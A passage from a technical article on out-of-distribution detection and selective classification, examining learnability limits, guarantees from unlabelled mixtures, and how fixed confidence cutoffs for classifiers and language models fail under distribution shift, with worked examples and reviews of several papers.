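- If π is 50%, the best cutoff is −0.5, and it is wrong on 31% of inputs.
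- If π is nearly 1, the best rule rejects nearly everything and makes almost no errors.

The algorithm receives the same kind of training data in all three cases, so it can't tell which rule to return. Fang and colleagues use this to show that a problem is learnable only if the lowest possible risk on the mixture equals the weighted average of the lowest possible risks on familiar and novel inputs separately. Here, both separate risks are zero, but the lowest risk on an equal mixture is 31%, so the condition fails.

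Even if the familiar and novel sources don't overlap, so that no input could come from both, detection is not learnable when the available rules have a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input and can accept infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a family of rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. It is generally finite for neural networks of a fixed size, which is enough to make ordinary classification learnable. It is not enough for novelty detection, because familiar examples alone don't determine where a rule should start rejecting.

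Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty also applies to learning a good score. Their theorems show that no algorithm can approach the best result on every novel source, though some detectors may still work on some sources.

Fang and colleagues also prove that if inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For any chosen margin, each familiar distribution must have a single rule whose error is within that margin of the lowest possible, both on familiar inputs and on every novel source permitted alongside them. They expect detection to be learnable when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both class and style, which fits the lower miss rates on far data. But we can't tell from familiar examples whether future novel inputs will differ this clearly.

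In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider these negative results too pessimistic. Several become positive under the weaker definition they use, non-uniform learnability, which doesn't require one sample size to be enough for every case. But a developer who doesn't know which case applies may still not know whether 1,000 examples are enough.

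### A guarantee from an unlabelled mixture

The developer can bound the miss rate by adding information about the novel inputs, even without labelled examples. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, use a clean set of familiar inputs, an unlabelled mix of familiar and novel ones, and an upper bound on the novel fraction π in that mix. Their motivating example is a survey of freshwater insects. A new sample will contain some species that the classifier never learned, and biologists may have a reasonable idea of how many specimens will belong to those species.

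For any cutoff t, let F(t), G(t) and M(t) be the shares of familiar, novel and mixed inputs that score below t. Because M(t) = (1 − π)F(t) + πG(t),

G(t) = (M(t) − (1 − π)F(t)) / π.

G(t) is the detection rate at cutoff t. The developer can estimate F from the clean set and M from the mixture, then choose the lowest cutoff at which the estimate of G reaches the target.

In the example with novel scores centred at −1, let π be 10%. The cutoff of −1.645 rejects 5% of the clean set and 7.1% of the mixture, so the formula gives a detection rate of about 26%. To catch 95% of novel inputs, the developer has to raise the cutoff to 0.645, which rejects 74% of familiar inputs. If the novel scores were centred at −3, a cutoff of −1.355 would catch 95% of novel inputs and reject only 8.8% of familiar ones. The method can therefore provide its guarantee even with a poor score, but it may reject too many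 familiar inputs to be useful.

Sampling error makes the estimate of G uncertain. If the developer aims for an estimated miss rate of q, the true rate is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that each of the two sets contains

n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)²

examples. For q, ε and δ all equal to 5%, the miss rate is at most 10% with 95% confidence. This takes about 7,900 examples per set when π is 50%, 315,000 when it is 10% and 35 million when it is 1%. The numbers grow so quickly because the formula for G divides by π. At π = 1%, an error of 0.1 points in M becomes an error of 10 points in the detection rate.

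Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues found that the required sample sizes are rather conservative. They targeted 95% detection on six UCI datasets and two image datasets. With roughly 1,500 to 14,000 examples per set, detection was close to the target on three of the UCI datasets and both image datasets. False-rejection rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on the UCI datasets and were higher on the image datasets.

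A developer who knows only an upper bound π′ on π can use π′ in the same formula. This lowers the estimated detection rate, so the method chooses a more cautious cutoff. In the example, using 20% instead of the true 10% lowers the estimate at a cutoff of −1.645 from 26% to 15%. Reaching an estimated detection rate of 95% would then require rejecting 91% of familiar inputs instead of 74%. In the experiments on UCI data, overestimating π by at most one percentage point raised the false-rejection rate by 1 to 34 points.

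Using an upper bound also requires an "admissible" detector, one that rejects at least as large a share of the mixture as of the clean set at every cutoff. Novel scores centred at +1 would violate this condition.

The guarantee also assumes that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. The share of novel inputs may change, but the guarantee doesn't cover a new kind of novel input, which can have any miss rate. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues note that a guarantee of this form makes no sense against an adversary, who doesn't draw inputs from a fixed distribution. The familiar inputs in the mixture must also match the clean set, since the formula would otherwise treat drift as contamination.

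### A cutoff that varies with the input

Knowing the full distribution of novel inputs would improve more than the position of a single cutoff. *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) derives the best rule for a system that should reject both novel inputs and familiar ones it would probably get wrong.

Let a wrong answer to a familiar input cost w, rejecting a familiar input cost a, and accepting a novel input cost b, scaled so that the three add up to 1. These costs also reflect how common novel inputs are. Let p(x) be the true probability of the most likely class for a familiar input x, and let r(x) be the density of novel inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones. The best rule rejects x when

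w(1 − p(x)) + b·r(x) > a,

which is the same as rejecting it when

p(x) < 1 − (a − b·r(x)) / w.

The right-hand side is a cutoff on the class probability, and it rises with r(x). Suppose w is 0.8 and a and b are both 0.1. Where novel inputs never occur, r(x) is 0 and the cutoff is 0.875. Where they are half as dense as familiar inputs, the cutoff is 0.9375. Where they are denser than familiar inputs, the cutoff is above 1 and the system rejects x however confident the classifier is.

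If accepting a novel input carries no penalty, b is 0 and the formula reduces to Chow's rule, which uses a fixed cutoff. If wrong answers to familiar inputs carry no penalty, w is 0 and only the density ratio matters. When neither is 0, Narasimhan and colleagues show that a fixed cutoff on the softmax score can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions, because the score contains no information about where novel inputs occur.

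The rule requires an estimate of the density ratio r(x). For developers with only in-distribution data, Narasimhan and colleagues offer a version that replaces the ratio with an existing novelty score. This works only to the extent that the score behaves like the ratio. Using a score that measures only how common an input is among familiar data, for example, amounts to assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Their other version estimates the ratio using an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel inputs, such as data collected from a system already in use, so it depends on later novel inputs resembling those in the mixture.

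The extra loss from using estimates is at most four times the average error in the class probabilities and in a rescaled version of the density ratio. But half the weight in that average falls on novel inputs, so the developer can't calculate the bound from in-distribution data alone.

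## How a fixed cutoff behaves when deployment data change

The guarantees for a cutoff assume that familiar inputs keep coming from the same source as the calibration set. After launch, a clinic may buy a new camera, or users may start asking harder questions. Such changes shift the scores, and because the cutoff τ stays fixed, the system's error rates change too.

Suppose again that the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a cutoff of −1.645 rejects 5% of these inputs. If a change in the data lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the system also rejects inputs that would have scored between −1.645 and −1.145, and its false-rejection rate rises to 12.6%. If every score instead rises by half a standard deviation, the rate falls to 1.6%. The table also includes two other target rates.

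| Target α | False-rejection rate after scores fall | After scores rise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36.6% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

A fall in scores increases strict (low) target rates by the largest factor, because the tail of the distribution thins out quickly. The same fall multiplies a 1% rate by 3.4 and a 20% rate by only 1.8. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it reduces only sampling error, which with 1,000 examples typically moves a 5% rate by about 0.7 percentage points. This shift in scores moves it by 7.6 points.

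The rejection rate can also change while the average score stays the same, so someone who monitors only the average will miss the change. If the standard deviation grows by a quarter, the same cutoff rejects 9.4% of familiar inputs.

People tend to notice when scores fall, because the dermatologist gets two and a half times as many referrals. A rise is easier to miss, since fewer referrals look like an improvement. But whatever raised the familiar scores may have raised the novel ones too. If novel scores were centred at −1 and also rise by half a standard deviation, the system catches 13% of novel inputs instead of 26%.

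### The same scores with more mistakes

Selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs, depends on how those inputs' scores are distributed and on how often the classifier is wrong at each score, and either can change without the other.

In the earlier example with a 5% target, the cutoff accepted one group of inputs with a 1% chance of error and an equally large group with an 8% chance, so the selective risk was 4.5%. If the second group becomes nine times as common as the first, selective risk rises to 7.3%. It can't exceed 8% as long as the error rate within each group stays the same. A developer who accepts only inputs whose own chance of error is below 5% would stay within the target under any such change, but would have to abstain on the whole second group.

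There is no such ceiling if the relation between score and correctness changes. A language model may give equally high confidence scores on a new subject where it makes more mistakes. The system in the first table of counts accepted 950 of 1,000 in-distribution inputs and got 45 of those wrong. If mistakes become twice as common at every score, it still accepts 950 inputs but gets 90 wrong. Selective risk doubles to 9.5%, but the acceptance rate and the distribution of scores don't change, so no one can detect the increase without labels.

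### Corrupted images and a different hospital

Real changes usually do both. Jaeger and colleagues tested image classifiers on altered or unfamiliar versions of their known classes, and summarised each result by AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over the whole range of cutoffs. The figures here are for the softmax score on a convolutional network.

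| Data | Change | AURC before | AURC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blur, noise and other corruptions | 0.6% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blur, noise and other corruptions | 7.0% | 28.9% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | Different hospital | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| BREEDS (animals and objects) | Unseen subtypes of known classes | 0.8% | 17.5% |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | New source | 6.2% | 7.0% |

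An average over cutoffs doesn't show what happens at any one of them, but when it rises from 1% to 14%, a cutoff that accepts the same share of slides as before will generally let through many more errors. The last row shows that some shifts are nearly harmless. A better classifier reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. For a vision transformer pretrained on a large photo collection, the average rose from 0.01% on the original tissue slides to about 6% at the new hospital.

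We should expect more errors if the classifier gets worse. The score might still rank all the right answers above the wrong ones, and then a higher cutoff would exclude the extra errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a system falls short of this perfect ranking. A classifier that is right on 80% of inputs could accept at most 80% of them without error. If it accepted 90%, at most 80/90, or 88.9%, of its accepted answers could be right.

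Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with increasingly severe corruptions and on Camelyon17 slides from a different hospital than the training slides. The accuracy of accepted answers fell further below the ideal as the shift grew, and they conclude that abstention "no longer isolates easy inputs".

Some of that widening would occur even if the score were no worse at ranking, because there are more mistakes to sort out. If a score ranks inputs at random, accepted answers are exactly as accurate as all answers. At low acceptance rates, their accuracy is therefore 5 points below the ideal when the classifier is 95% accurate, and 30 points below when it is 70% accurate. Whether or not the ranking has worsened, the developer can't restore the old combination of error rate and acceptance rate by moving τ. A higher cutoff may bring the error rate back down, but only by rejecting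 many more inputs.

### An 11% violation rate without any shift

The most detailed tests of a single fixed cutoff use language models. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer the 1,172 multiple-choice science questions in ARC Challenge. Their main confidence score is equivalent to the softmax probability of the chosen option. For a target selective risk of 10% and a failure probability δ of 5%, they tried 100 candidate cutoffs and kept the lowest one whose Clopper–Pearson bound was within the target.

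Each of the 500 trials split the questions at random into a calibration half and a test half. A trial counts as a violation if more than 10% of the accepted test answers are wrong. With no shift, violations should occur in at most about 5% of trials, but they occurred in 11% for Qwen3-4B and 9% for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, about 586 questions, which makes the bound loose. That seems wrong, because a smaller set produces a higher Clopper–Pearson bound, which makes it harder for a cutoff to pass. Two other features of the test are more likely causes.

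The procedure searches 100 cutoffs and picks the most permissive, but the bound doesn't account for this selection. The paper's main method applies a Bonferroni correction across groups of questions, not across cutoffs.

The way the trials are scored probably matters at least as much. The guarantee concerns the true selective risk, while the trials check the error rate on a finite test half. The two halves also come from one pool, so a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves unusually many for the test half. Suppose a cutoff fixed in advance accepts 1,000 questions from the pool, 500 in each half, and 89 of the answers are wrong. The cutoff passes if the calibration half contains at most 38 of these errors, but the test half then contains at least 51. That exceeds the 10% target, so the trial counts as a violation. This happens in about 9% of random splits, even though the error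 rate over all 1,000 accepted questions is 8.9%, which is within the target.

So a valid bound could produce most of the 11% by itself. One of the paper's comparisons fits this explanation. When a redundant group halved δ to 2.5%, violations for Qwen3-4B fell to 5.4%, again about twice the nominal rate. The 11% is therefore weak evidence against the bound, but it is the right baseline for the tests with a shift.

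### Harder questions

Salem and colleagues next divided the questions into easy, medium and hard. The calibration set had equal numbers of each. In the test set, half were hard, a third were medium and a sixth were easy.

| Model | No shift, one cutoff | Harder mix, one cutoff | Harder mix, separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 11% |

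These figures are the shares of trials in which more than 10% of accepted answers were wrong. The average selective risk changed much less. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 7.0% to 9.9%, still just under the 10% target. Because the average was so close to the target and the standard deviation across trials was 2.8 percentage points, nearly half of the trials exceeded it.

A change in the mix of questions can raise the selective risk by itself. In a hypothetical example, the cutoff accepts all easy questions with a 2% error rate, all medium ones with a 6% error rate, and 60% of hard ones, with an 18% error rate among those accepted. With equal numbers of each kind, the selective risk is 7.2%. With the harder mix it is 9.7%, although the model is no worse at any kind of question.

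Separate cutoffs for the three levels avoided violations for two of the models, since each level then has to meet the target by itself. They also seem stricter than necessary. Selective risk for Qwen3-4B was only 3.4%. In the test without a shift, the paper's own method, which sets cutoffs for each level, answered 48% of questions, compared with 85% for the single cutoff. Gemma-3-4B did poorly with either approach because its confidence scores rank its answers badly.

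This test is somewhat circular because "hard" meant that the model had low confidence, and the cutoff uses the same confidence. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated it with difficulty ratings based on a different model's confidence. A single cutoff then exceeded the target in 31% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 36% for Llama-3.1-8B and 39% for Gemma-3-4B. Separate cutoffs exceeded it in 2%, 2% and 7% of trials, respectively. The circular definition had exaggerated the problem for Qwen3-4B but understated it for the other two models.

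### A new prompt

A developer can also cause a shift by changing the prompt, even if users' questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a cutoff for Qwen3-4B with their default prompt, then tried two other versions, one with formal academic phrasing and one that asked the model to reason step by step.

| Prompt | Selective risk, old cutoff | Accepted, old cutoff | Selective risk, new cutoff | Accepted, new cutoff |
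|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 86.9% | – | – |
| Formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |

Formal phrasing made almost no difference. With the reasoning prompt, a fifth of the accepted answers were wrong, twice the target. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of questions.

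According to the paper, reasoning prompts spread the model's probability over more options, which lowers its confidence even when it is right. This explains why the old cutoff accepted fewer questions, but it can't fully explain the errors. A uniform drop in confidence would have made the old cutoff stricter, so the answers that still passed should have been more reliable. The relation between confidence and correctness must also have changed.

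The rise in rejected questions from 13% to 33% could mislead whoever maintains the system. They would probably notice it and lower the cutoff, which here would have let through even more wrong answers.

### Another dataset

In a third test, Salem and colleagues set the cutoff on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test with ten options per question instead of four, and applied it to ARC Challenge. They report how many questions the models answered but not how many of those answers were wrong, so the test measures only how many answers were lost.

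With Llama-3.1-8B, the cutoff transferred from MMLU-Pro accepted only 29% of ARC questions, compared with 70% for a cutoff calibrated on ARC. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none. The transfer itself may have little to do with this, because there was no usable cutoff to transfer. The paper reports elsewhere that both models are too weak on MMLU-Pro to answer a useful share of its questions at a 10% target.

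Labelled examples from the new dataset worked better than borrowed ones. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Labelled ARC questions | Accepted, ARC questions only | Accepted, MMLU-Pro and ARC combined |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

The first row contains a zero because this target requires at least 29 accepted answers. With 100 or more questions, adding the MMLU-Pro data made the results worse overall because its harder questions kept the cutoff too high.

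Salem and colleagues also tried to transfer cutoffs from NQ Open to TriviaQA, both sets of open-ended questions. The models answered nothing under any strategy, and they conclude that such datasets are incompatible for transfer. But one strategy used only labelled TriviaQA questions, up to 500 of them, and it also failed, so the problem must lie at least partly with the models or their scores on TriviaQA.

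### Nine environments and several rules

These tests changed one thing at a time and mostly used one score. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, compared several scores and ways of choosing the cutoff on language models that pick from a list of options, as a program might do to route customer messages. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3 three times each and tested every version in nine shifted environments, which makes 27 tests per model size. The environments included:

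- bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents
- financial posts with 20 topics
- MMLU, a set of exam questions
- news articles with very unequal numbers per topic
- familiar questions with the options reordered, reworded or joined by a near-duplicate

The calibration data came from four familiar tasks and, for some rules, also from two "proxy" tasks that stood in for unknown shifts. Most of the rules certify a cutoff by testing candidates from highest to lowest. The target selective risk was 10%, with δ = 10%.

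| Score and source of the cutoff | 0.6B: accepted | 0.6B: errors | 0.6B: tests over 10% | 4B: accepted | 4B: errors | 4B: tests over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, familiar and proxy data pooled | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Learned score, familiar and proxy data pooled | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Learned score, familiar data only | 35.4% | 5.3% | 4 of 27 | 61.2% | 6.6% | 6 of 27 |
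| Learned score, stricter of the familiar and proxy cutoffs | 35.0% | 5.2% | 3 of 27 | 52.0% | 3.6% | 2 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

The learned score is a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is right from the largest probability, its lead over the second largest, the entropy and the number of options. A conformal prediction set lists enough options to include the right one at a chosen rate, and the system answers only when the list has a single entry. That rate is guaranteed over all inputs, not over accepted answers alone, so errors among accepted answers often exceed a set limit.

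In the first two rows, the softmax score and the learned score ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well within the shifted environments. On the smaller model, their AURCs were 0.229 and 0.228. Yet with the same calibration data and the same test, the softmax cutoff broke the limit three times as often. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a given top probability means something different with 4 options than with 77, and that the learned score can adjust for this. A fixed cutoff needs a given score to imply a similar error rate in every environment, as well as good ranking within each one.

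The low error rates in the table somewhat overstate performance, because an environment in which the system answers nothing counts as having no errors. In a follow-up on one of the three runs, the pooled cutoff on the learned score accepted none of the bank messages or financial posts on either model, so those environments could not exceed the limit. Rejecting them was sensible, since the smaller model was wrong on 30% to 60% of even its most confident 5% of decisions on these sets. The problem is worse at a 5% target, where the familiar data yielded no usable cutoff for the smaller model, so it abstained on every shifted input and recorded no violations. The counts also overstate the amount of independent evidence, because the three versions of each model answered the same test items. The rule with the fewest violations, the stricter of two cutoffs, came from an analysis done after the fact,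 so Saeed and colleagues want it confirmed on other shifts.

MMLU was the clearest case of confident mistakes. Its questions resemble the familiar ones, and the larger model accepted two-thirds of them under the pooled cutoff, with an error rate of 16%. All 50 simulated streams of MMLU questions exceeded the 10% error limit. Switching to a stricter cutoff after an alarm lowered the error rate only to 12.5%, and 84% of the streams still exceeded the limit.

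The shift in the unevenly distributed news articles did little harm, though some monitors rarely detected it. Monitors based on confidence or on the inputs themselves detected it in at most 1% of streams, because each article looked normal on its own. Comparing how often the model predicted each topic detected it in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one. The average error rate among accepted articles stayed between 5% and 9%, so the cutoff remained mostly effective.

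Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some answer lists, so every remaining option was wrong. These questions are close to novel inputs. With the pooled cutoff on the learned score, the smaller model still answered 64% of them and the larger one 83%.

### A cutoff that carried over

In one case, a cutoff worked on a new dataset with little trouble. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), a language model splits a long answer into separate claims and states its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim is below the cutoff, the model replaces the claim with a vaguer version that meets the cutoff, such as a year of birth instead of an exact date, or drops the claim if no version does.

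To set the cutoff, Goren and colleagues find, for each calibration claim, the lowest value at which the claim is correct, either as written or in a vaguer form. They sort the n values and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − r*), rounded up. If a new claim is exchangeable with the calibration claims, this cutoff is high enough for it with probability at least 1 − r*. An average answer contains 50 to 60 claims, and claims from the same answer are probably related, so the effective sample is smaller than n.

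They calibrated on LongFact, which has questions on 38 subjects from astronomy to computer science, and tested on FactScore, which has prompts for biographies. Averaged over five models, the error rate was higher on the biographies than on LongFact but stayed broadly in line with the target, most closely when the target was low. FactScore appears to be harder, since the method's AURC (lower is better) was 38.5% there and 22.1% on LongFact. The shift was therefore in the dangerous direction, toward harder questions, as in Salem and colleagues' test.

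These two results differ partly because the papers measure success differently. Goren and colleagues report average error rates, while Salem and colleagues count the trials that exceed the limit. The Qwen3-4B cutoff that failed in 47% of trials would also look acceptable by its average error rate, which was 9.9% against a target of 10%.

The method itself probably helps too. A low error target requires a high cutoff, which leaves mostly vague claims that are hard to get wrong on any subject. A multiple-choice system cannot make its answer vaguer, so it must either give that answer or abstain.

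The cases also differ in what changed. Moving from general questions to biographies changed the subject, but the models still followed the same instructions to state their confidence in single factual claims, so a claim made with 90% confidence may well have been about as reliable in both datasets. The reasoning prompt changed how the model arrived at its probabilities, and the old cutoff failed by a wide margin. The formal prompt left both the acceptance rate and the error rate nearly unchanged. The harder mix of questions is an intermediate case because it can raise the error rate without changing what a score means. It caused a problem mainly because the cutoff had a margin of only three percentage points.

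## Guarantees that hold under limited or known shifts

The cutoff that failed on a harder mix of questions had no guarantee covering that change. A developer can get one by assuming something about how deployment data will differ from the calibration data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a study of imitation learning, notes that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts requires either structural assumptions or a system that is allowed to abstain. Permission to abstain isn't enough for a cutoff fixed before launch, because the shifted inputs might all score above it.

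### A shift of limited size

The weakest assumption concerns only the size of the shift. Let d be the total variation distance between the score distributions of familiar inputs at calibration and after launch. By definition, the probability of any set of scores can rise by at most d. So if familiar inputs scored below τ with probability at most α at calibration, they do so with probability at most α + d after launch. The rise is at most d for each calibration set, so the average over calibration sets, which the rank argument bounds, also rises by at most d.

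In the earlier example where every score fell by half a standard deviation, d is about 20%. With α = 5%, the bound is 25%, while the actual false-rejection rate was 12.6%. The bound is higher because it covers the worst shift of that size, which would move a fifth of all familiar inputs from above the cutoff to below it.

Selective risk needs a slightly longer argument, and d now has to measure the change in scores and correctness together. Suppose the system had selective risk r at acceptance rate c:

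1. The share of all inputs that it accepted and got wrong was rc. After the shift, this share is at most rc + d.
2. The share that it accepted was c. After the shift, this share is at least c − d.
3. Selective risk is the first share divided by the second, so as long as d is less than c, it is at most (rc + d)/(c − d).

For r = 5%, c = 80% and d = 5%, the bound is (0.04 + 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.09/0.75, or 12%. A shift that changes 5% of the probability could more than double the error rate among accepted answers. The bound is a little pessimistic, since one shift of size d can't raise the share of wrong accepted answers by d and also lower the acceptance rate by d. In the worst case, the shift turns right accepted answers into wrong ones, which leaves the acceptance rate unchanged and gives an error rate of r + d/c, or 11.25%. This worst case is higher for systems that accept fewer answers.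 At an acceptance rate of 20%, the same r and d give 30%.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound that also covers calibration data that drifted during collection. The proof swaps the new input with a calibration example. For independent data, the swap changes the distribution at two positions, so the bound is roughly α + 2d. The direct argument avoids the factor of two by assuming that all the calibration examples came from one source.

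Their method also lets the developer give recent calibration examples more weight, if the weights are fixed in advance. Suppose each step back through 1,000 examples adds 0.01 percentage points to the distance from the newest input. With equal weights, the bound allows 10 extra percentage points of false rejections. If each example counts 1% less than the one after it, the bound falls to 2 points, but the total weight of the examples used to set the cutoff falls from 1,000 to 99.

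All these bounds depend on d, which nobody knows. Before launch there are no deployment inputs to compare. After launch, sampling noise makes the distance look larger than it is. For example, two samples of 1,000 scores from the same source, sorted into 20 equally likely bins, will typically appear to be about 8% apart. Novel inputs in the stream also add to the apparent distance. Comparing the inputs themselves is even less useful, because the distributions of photographs from two cameras might hardly overlap even when the classifier scores them almost identically. For selective risk, d also depends on which answers are right, so estimating it takes labels, and a developer with enough labelled deployment data to do that could measure the selective risk directly.

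Barber and colleagues point out that choosing weights requires only qualitative knowledge, such as a belief that drift is gradual. Such knowledge may be enough to pick a better cutoff, but it isn't enough to quantify the guarantee.

### A change in the mix of known groups

A much larger shift is harmless if it changes only how common each of several known groups is. Let group g make up a share q_g of deployment inputs, and let its acceptance rate be c_g and its selective risk r_g. The overall selective risk is

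Σ q_g c_g r_g / Σ q_g c_g.

If every r_g is at most r*, replacing each one with r* cannot lower the numerator, and the fraction then equals r*. The overall selective risk is therefore at most r* for every mix, including one made up entirely of the hardest group. The same argument works for false-rejection rates, with q_g as the only weights.

The proof requires the distribution within each group to stay the same. If a "hard questions" group covers both chemistry and law, and law questions come to make up a larger share of it, r_g itself can change.

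Meeting the target in every group takes more calibration data. A developer who sets a separate cutoff for each of ten groups and wants all ten bounds to hold at once has to split the failure probability δ among them. The table gives the smallest number of accepted examples that can pass at δ = 5% if none is an error and the developer tests only one cutoff per group.

| Target r* | One cutoff, no groups | Each of ten groups | Ten groups together |
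|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 | 510 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 | 1,040 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 | 5,280 |

Rare groups require even more data. If a group makes up 2% of the calibration source and the system accepts half of the group's examples, getting 51 accepted examples takes about 5,100 random draws. The developer can avoid most of this sampling by collecting examples from rare groups deliberately, since the proof doesn't depend on the proportions of groups in the calibration data. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which tests cutoffs for a laser-based object detector, notes that guarantees for separate subsets become uninformative when a subset has few data points.

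Salem and colleagues' separate cutoffs for easy, medium and hard questions held on the harder mix for two of three models. Their method arranges groups in a tree. The system first applies the cutoff for a question's finest group. If that group has no certified cutoff, or the question scores below it, the system tries the next group up, and finally a single cutoff for all questions. They leave out groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples. That minimum looks too low for their own settings, because when δ is split five ways, as on their science questions, a group needs at least 44 accepted examples, all correct, to pass at a 10% error target.

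The tree complicates the guarantee because an upper cutoff applies only to questions that the lower ones rejected, and these are harder than average. Salem and colleagues therefore calibrate each upper cutoff on those rejected questions. The version with an exact proof uses separate data for each level, but the version they deployed reuses the same data. In the worst case, this reuse could add 34 percentage points to the bound on their small dataset, though they measured less than one point on average. On the two better models, the method's acceptance rate was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single cutoff.

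The mixture proof also covers only the finest groups. Each upper cutoff applies to leftovers from several groups, so when the mix of groups changes, the leftovers change too and the cutoff's calibration no longer applies.

### Telling the groups apart after launch

A system with several cutoffs can choose one by the input's group if the group is labeled, for example with the hospital that sent a slide or the language of a message. Otherwise, it has to infer the group. Saeed and colleagues keep reference data for each familiar source and route a new input to the nearest one. If the input is farther from that source than 95% of the source's own data, the system treats it as unknown and applies a stricter cutoff. They claim a guarantee only within the known sources and say that none is possible for unseen shifts. In their tests, this routing made little difference to how often the system exceeded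 its error limit.

Guessing an input's group undermines the mixture proof, because the inputs assigned to each group are themselves a mixture of true groups. Suppose the groups are predicted classes, and a classifier labels 90% of melanomas and 2% of harmless moles "melanoma" and accepts all of these answers. On a calibration set of 500 melanomas and 500 moles, it accepts 460 melanoma answers, of which 10 (2.2%) are wrong. In a clinic where 50 of every 1,000 patients have melanoma, it accepts 64 such answers, of which 19 (30%) are wrong. A cutoff chosen for inputs predicted to be melanoma therefore loses its guarantee, even though nothing changed within either true class.

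A developer can limit false rejections in every class without knowing an input's true class by computing a quantile cutoff from each class's calibration examples and using the lowest one for all inputs. If the cutoffs for three classes are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, the system abstains below 0.40. Inputs from any class score below 0.40 no more often than they score below their own class's cutoff, so the false-rejection rate is at most α in every class and for every mix of classes. At α = 5%, this requires at least 19 calibration examples per class, or 19,000 for a classifier with a thousand classes. However, the system also accepts novel inputs that score between 0.40 and 0.70, some of which a higher cutoff would have rejected.

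The same idea works for selective risk when only the calibration data has group labels. The developer tests one cutoff in every group and uses it only if it passes in all of them. The system then applies that cutoff to every input, so it never has to identify a group. Each test can use the full δ, because a bad cutoff would have to pass even in the group where its risk is too high. For a single cutoff fixed in advance, 29 accepted examples per group can therefore be enough at a 10% target, instead of 51. But the cutoff has to be strict enough for the worst group, which limits how many inputs the system can answer in every group.

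### When one cutoff widens the gap between groups

For some groups, no ordinary cutoff will pass. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets where a shortcut usually gives the right answer (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*). In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this fluid with a tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for treatment.

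Raising a single global cutoff improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but the worst group often gained little or nothing. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, lowering the overall acceptance rate from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the cutoff rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong about people in that group when it was more confident.

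Part of any such gap could come from differences in the groups' accuracy before any abstention. Jones and colleagues checked this with a hypothetical system that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each cutoff but spreads its abstentions over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group than this system, so their confidence scores were adding to the advantage of the groups that already did well.

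Separate cutoffs for each group can't easily repair this. The groups are defined by both the shortcut and the true answer, as in "fluid but no tube", so a system that could recognise a case's group would already have made the diagnosis. Jones and colleagues instead used group labels in training to produce models with similar accuracy in every group. Raising the cutoff on those models then improved accuracy in every group.

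### Reweighting the calibration scores

Under covariate shift, the developer can sometimes correct the cutoff without dividing inputs into groups. The correction uses the density ratio w(x), which is how common an input like x is after launch divided by how common it was at calibration. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, let each calibration example count in proportion to its ratio. They designed the method for prediction intervals. Applied to a confidence score, it gives the p-value

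p(x) = (w(x) + sum of w over calibration examples with scores ≤ s(x)) / (w(x) + sum of w over all calibration examples),

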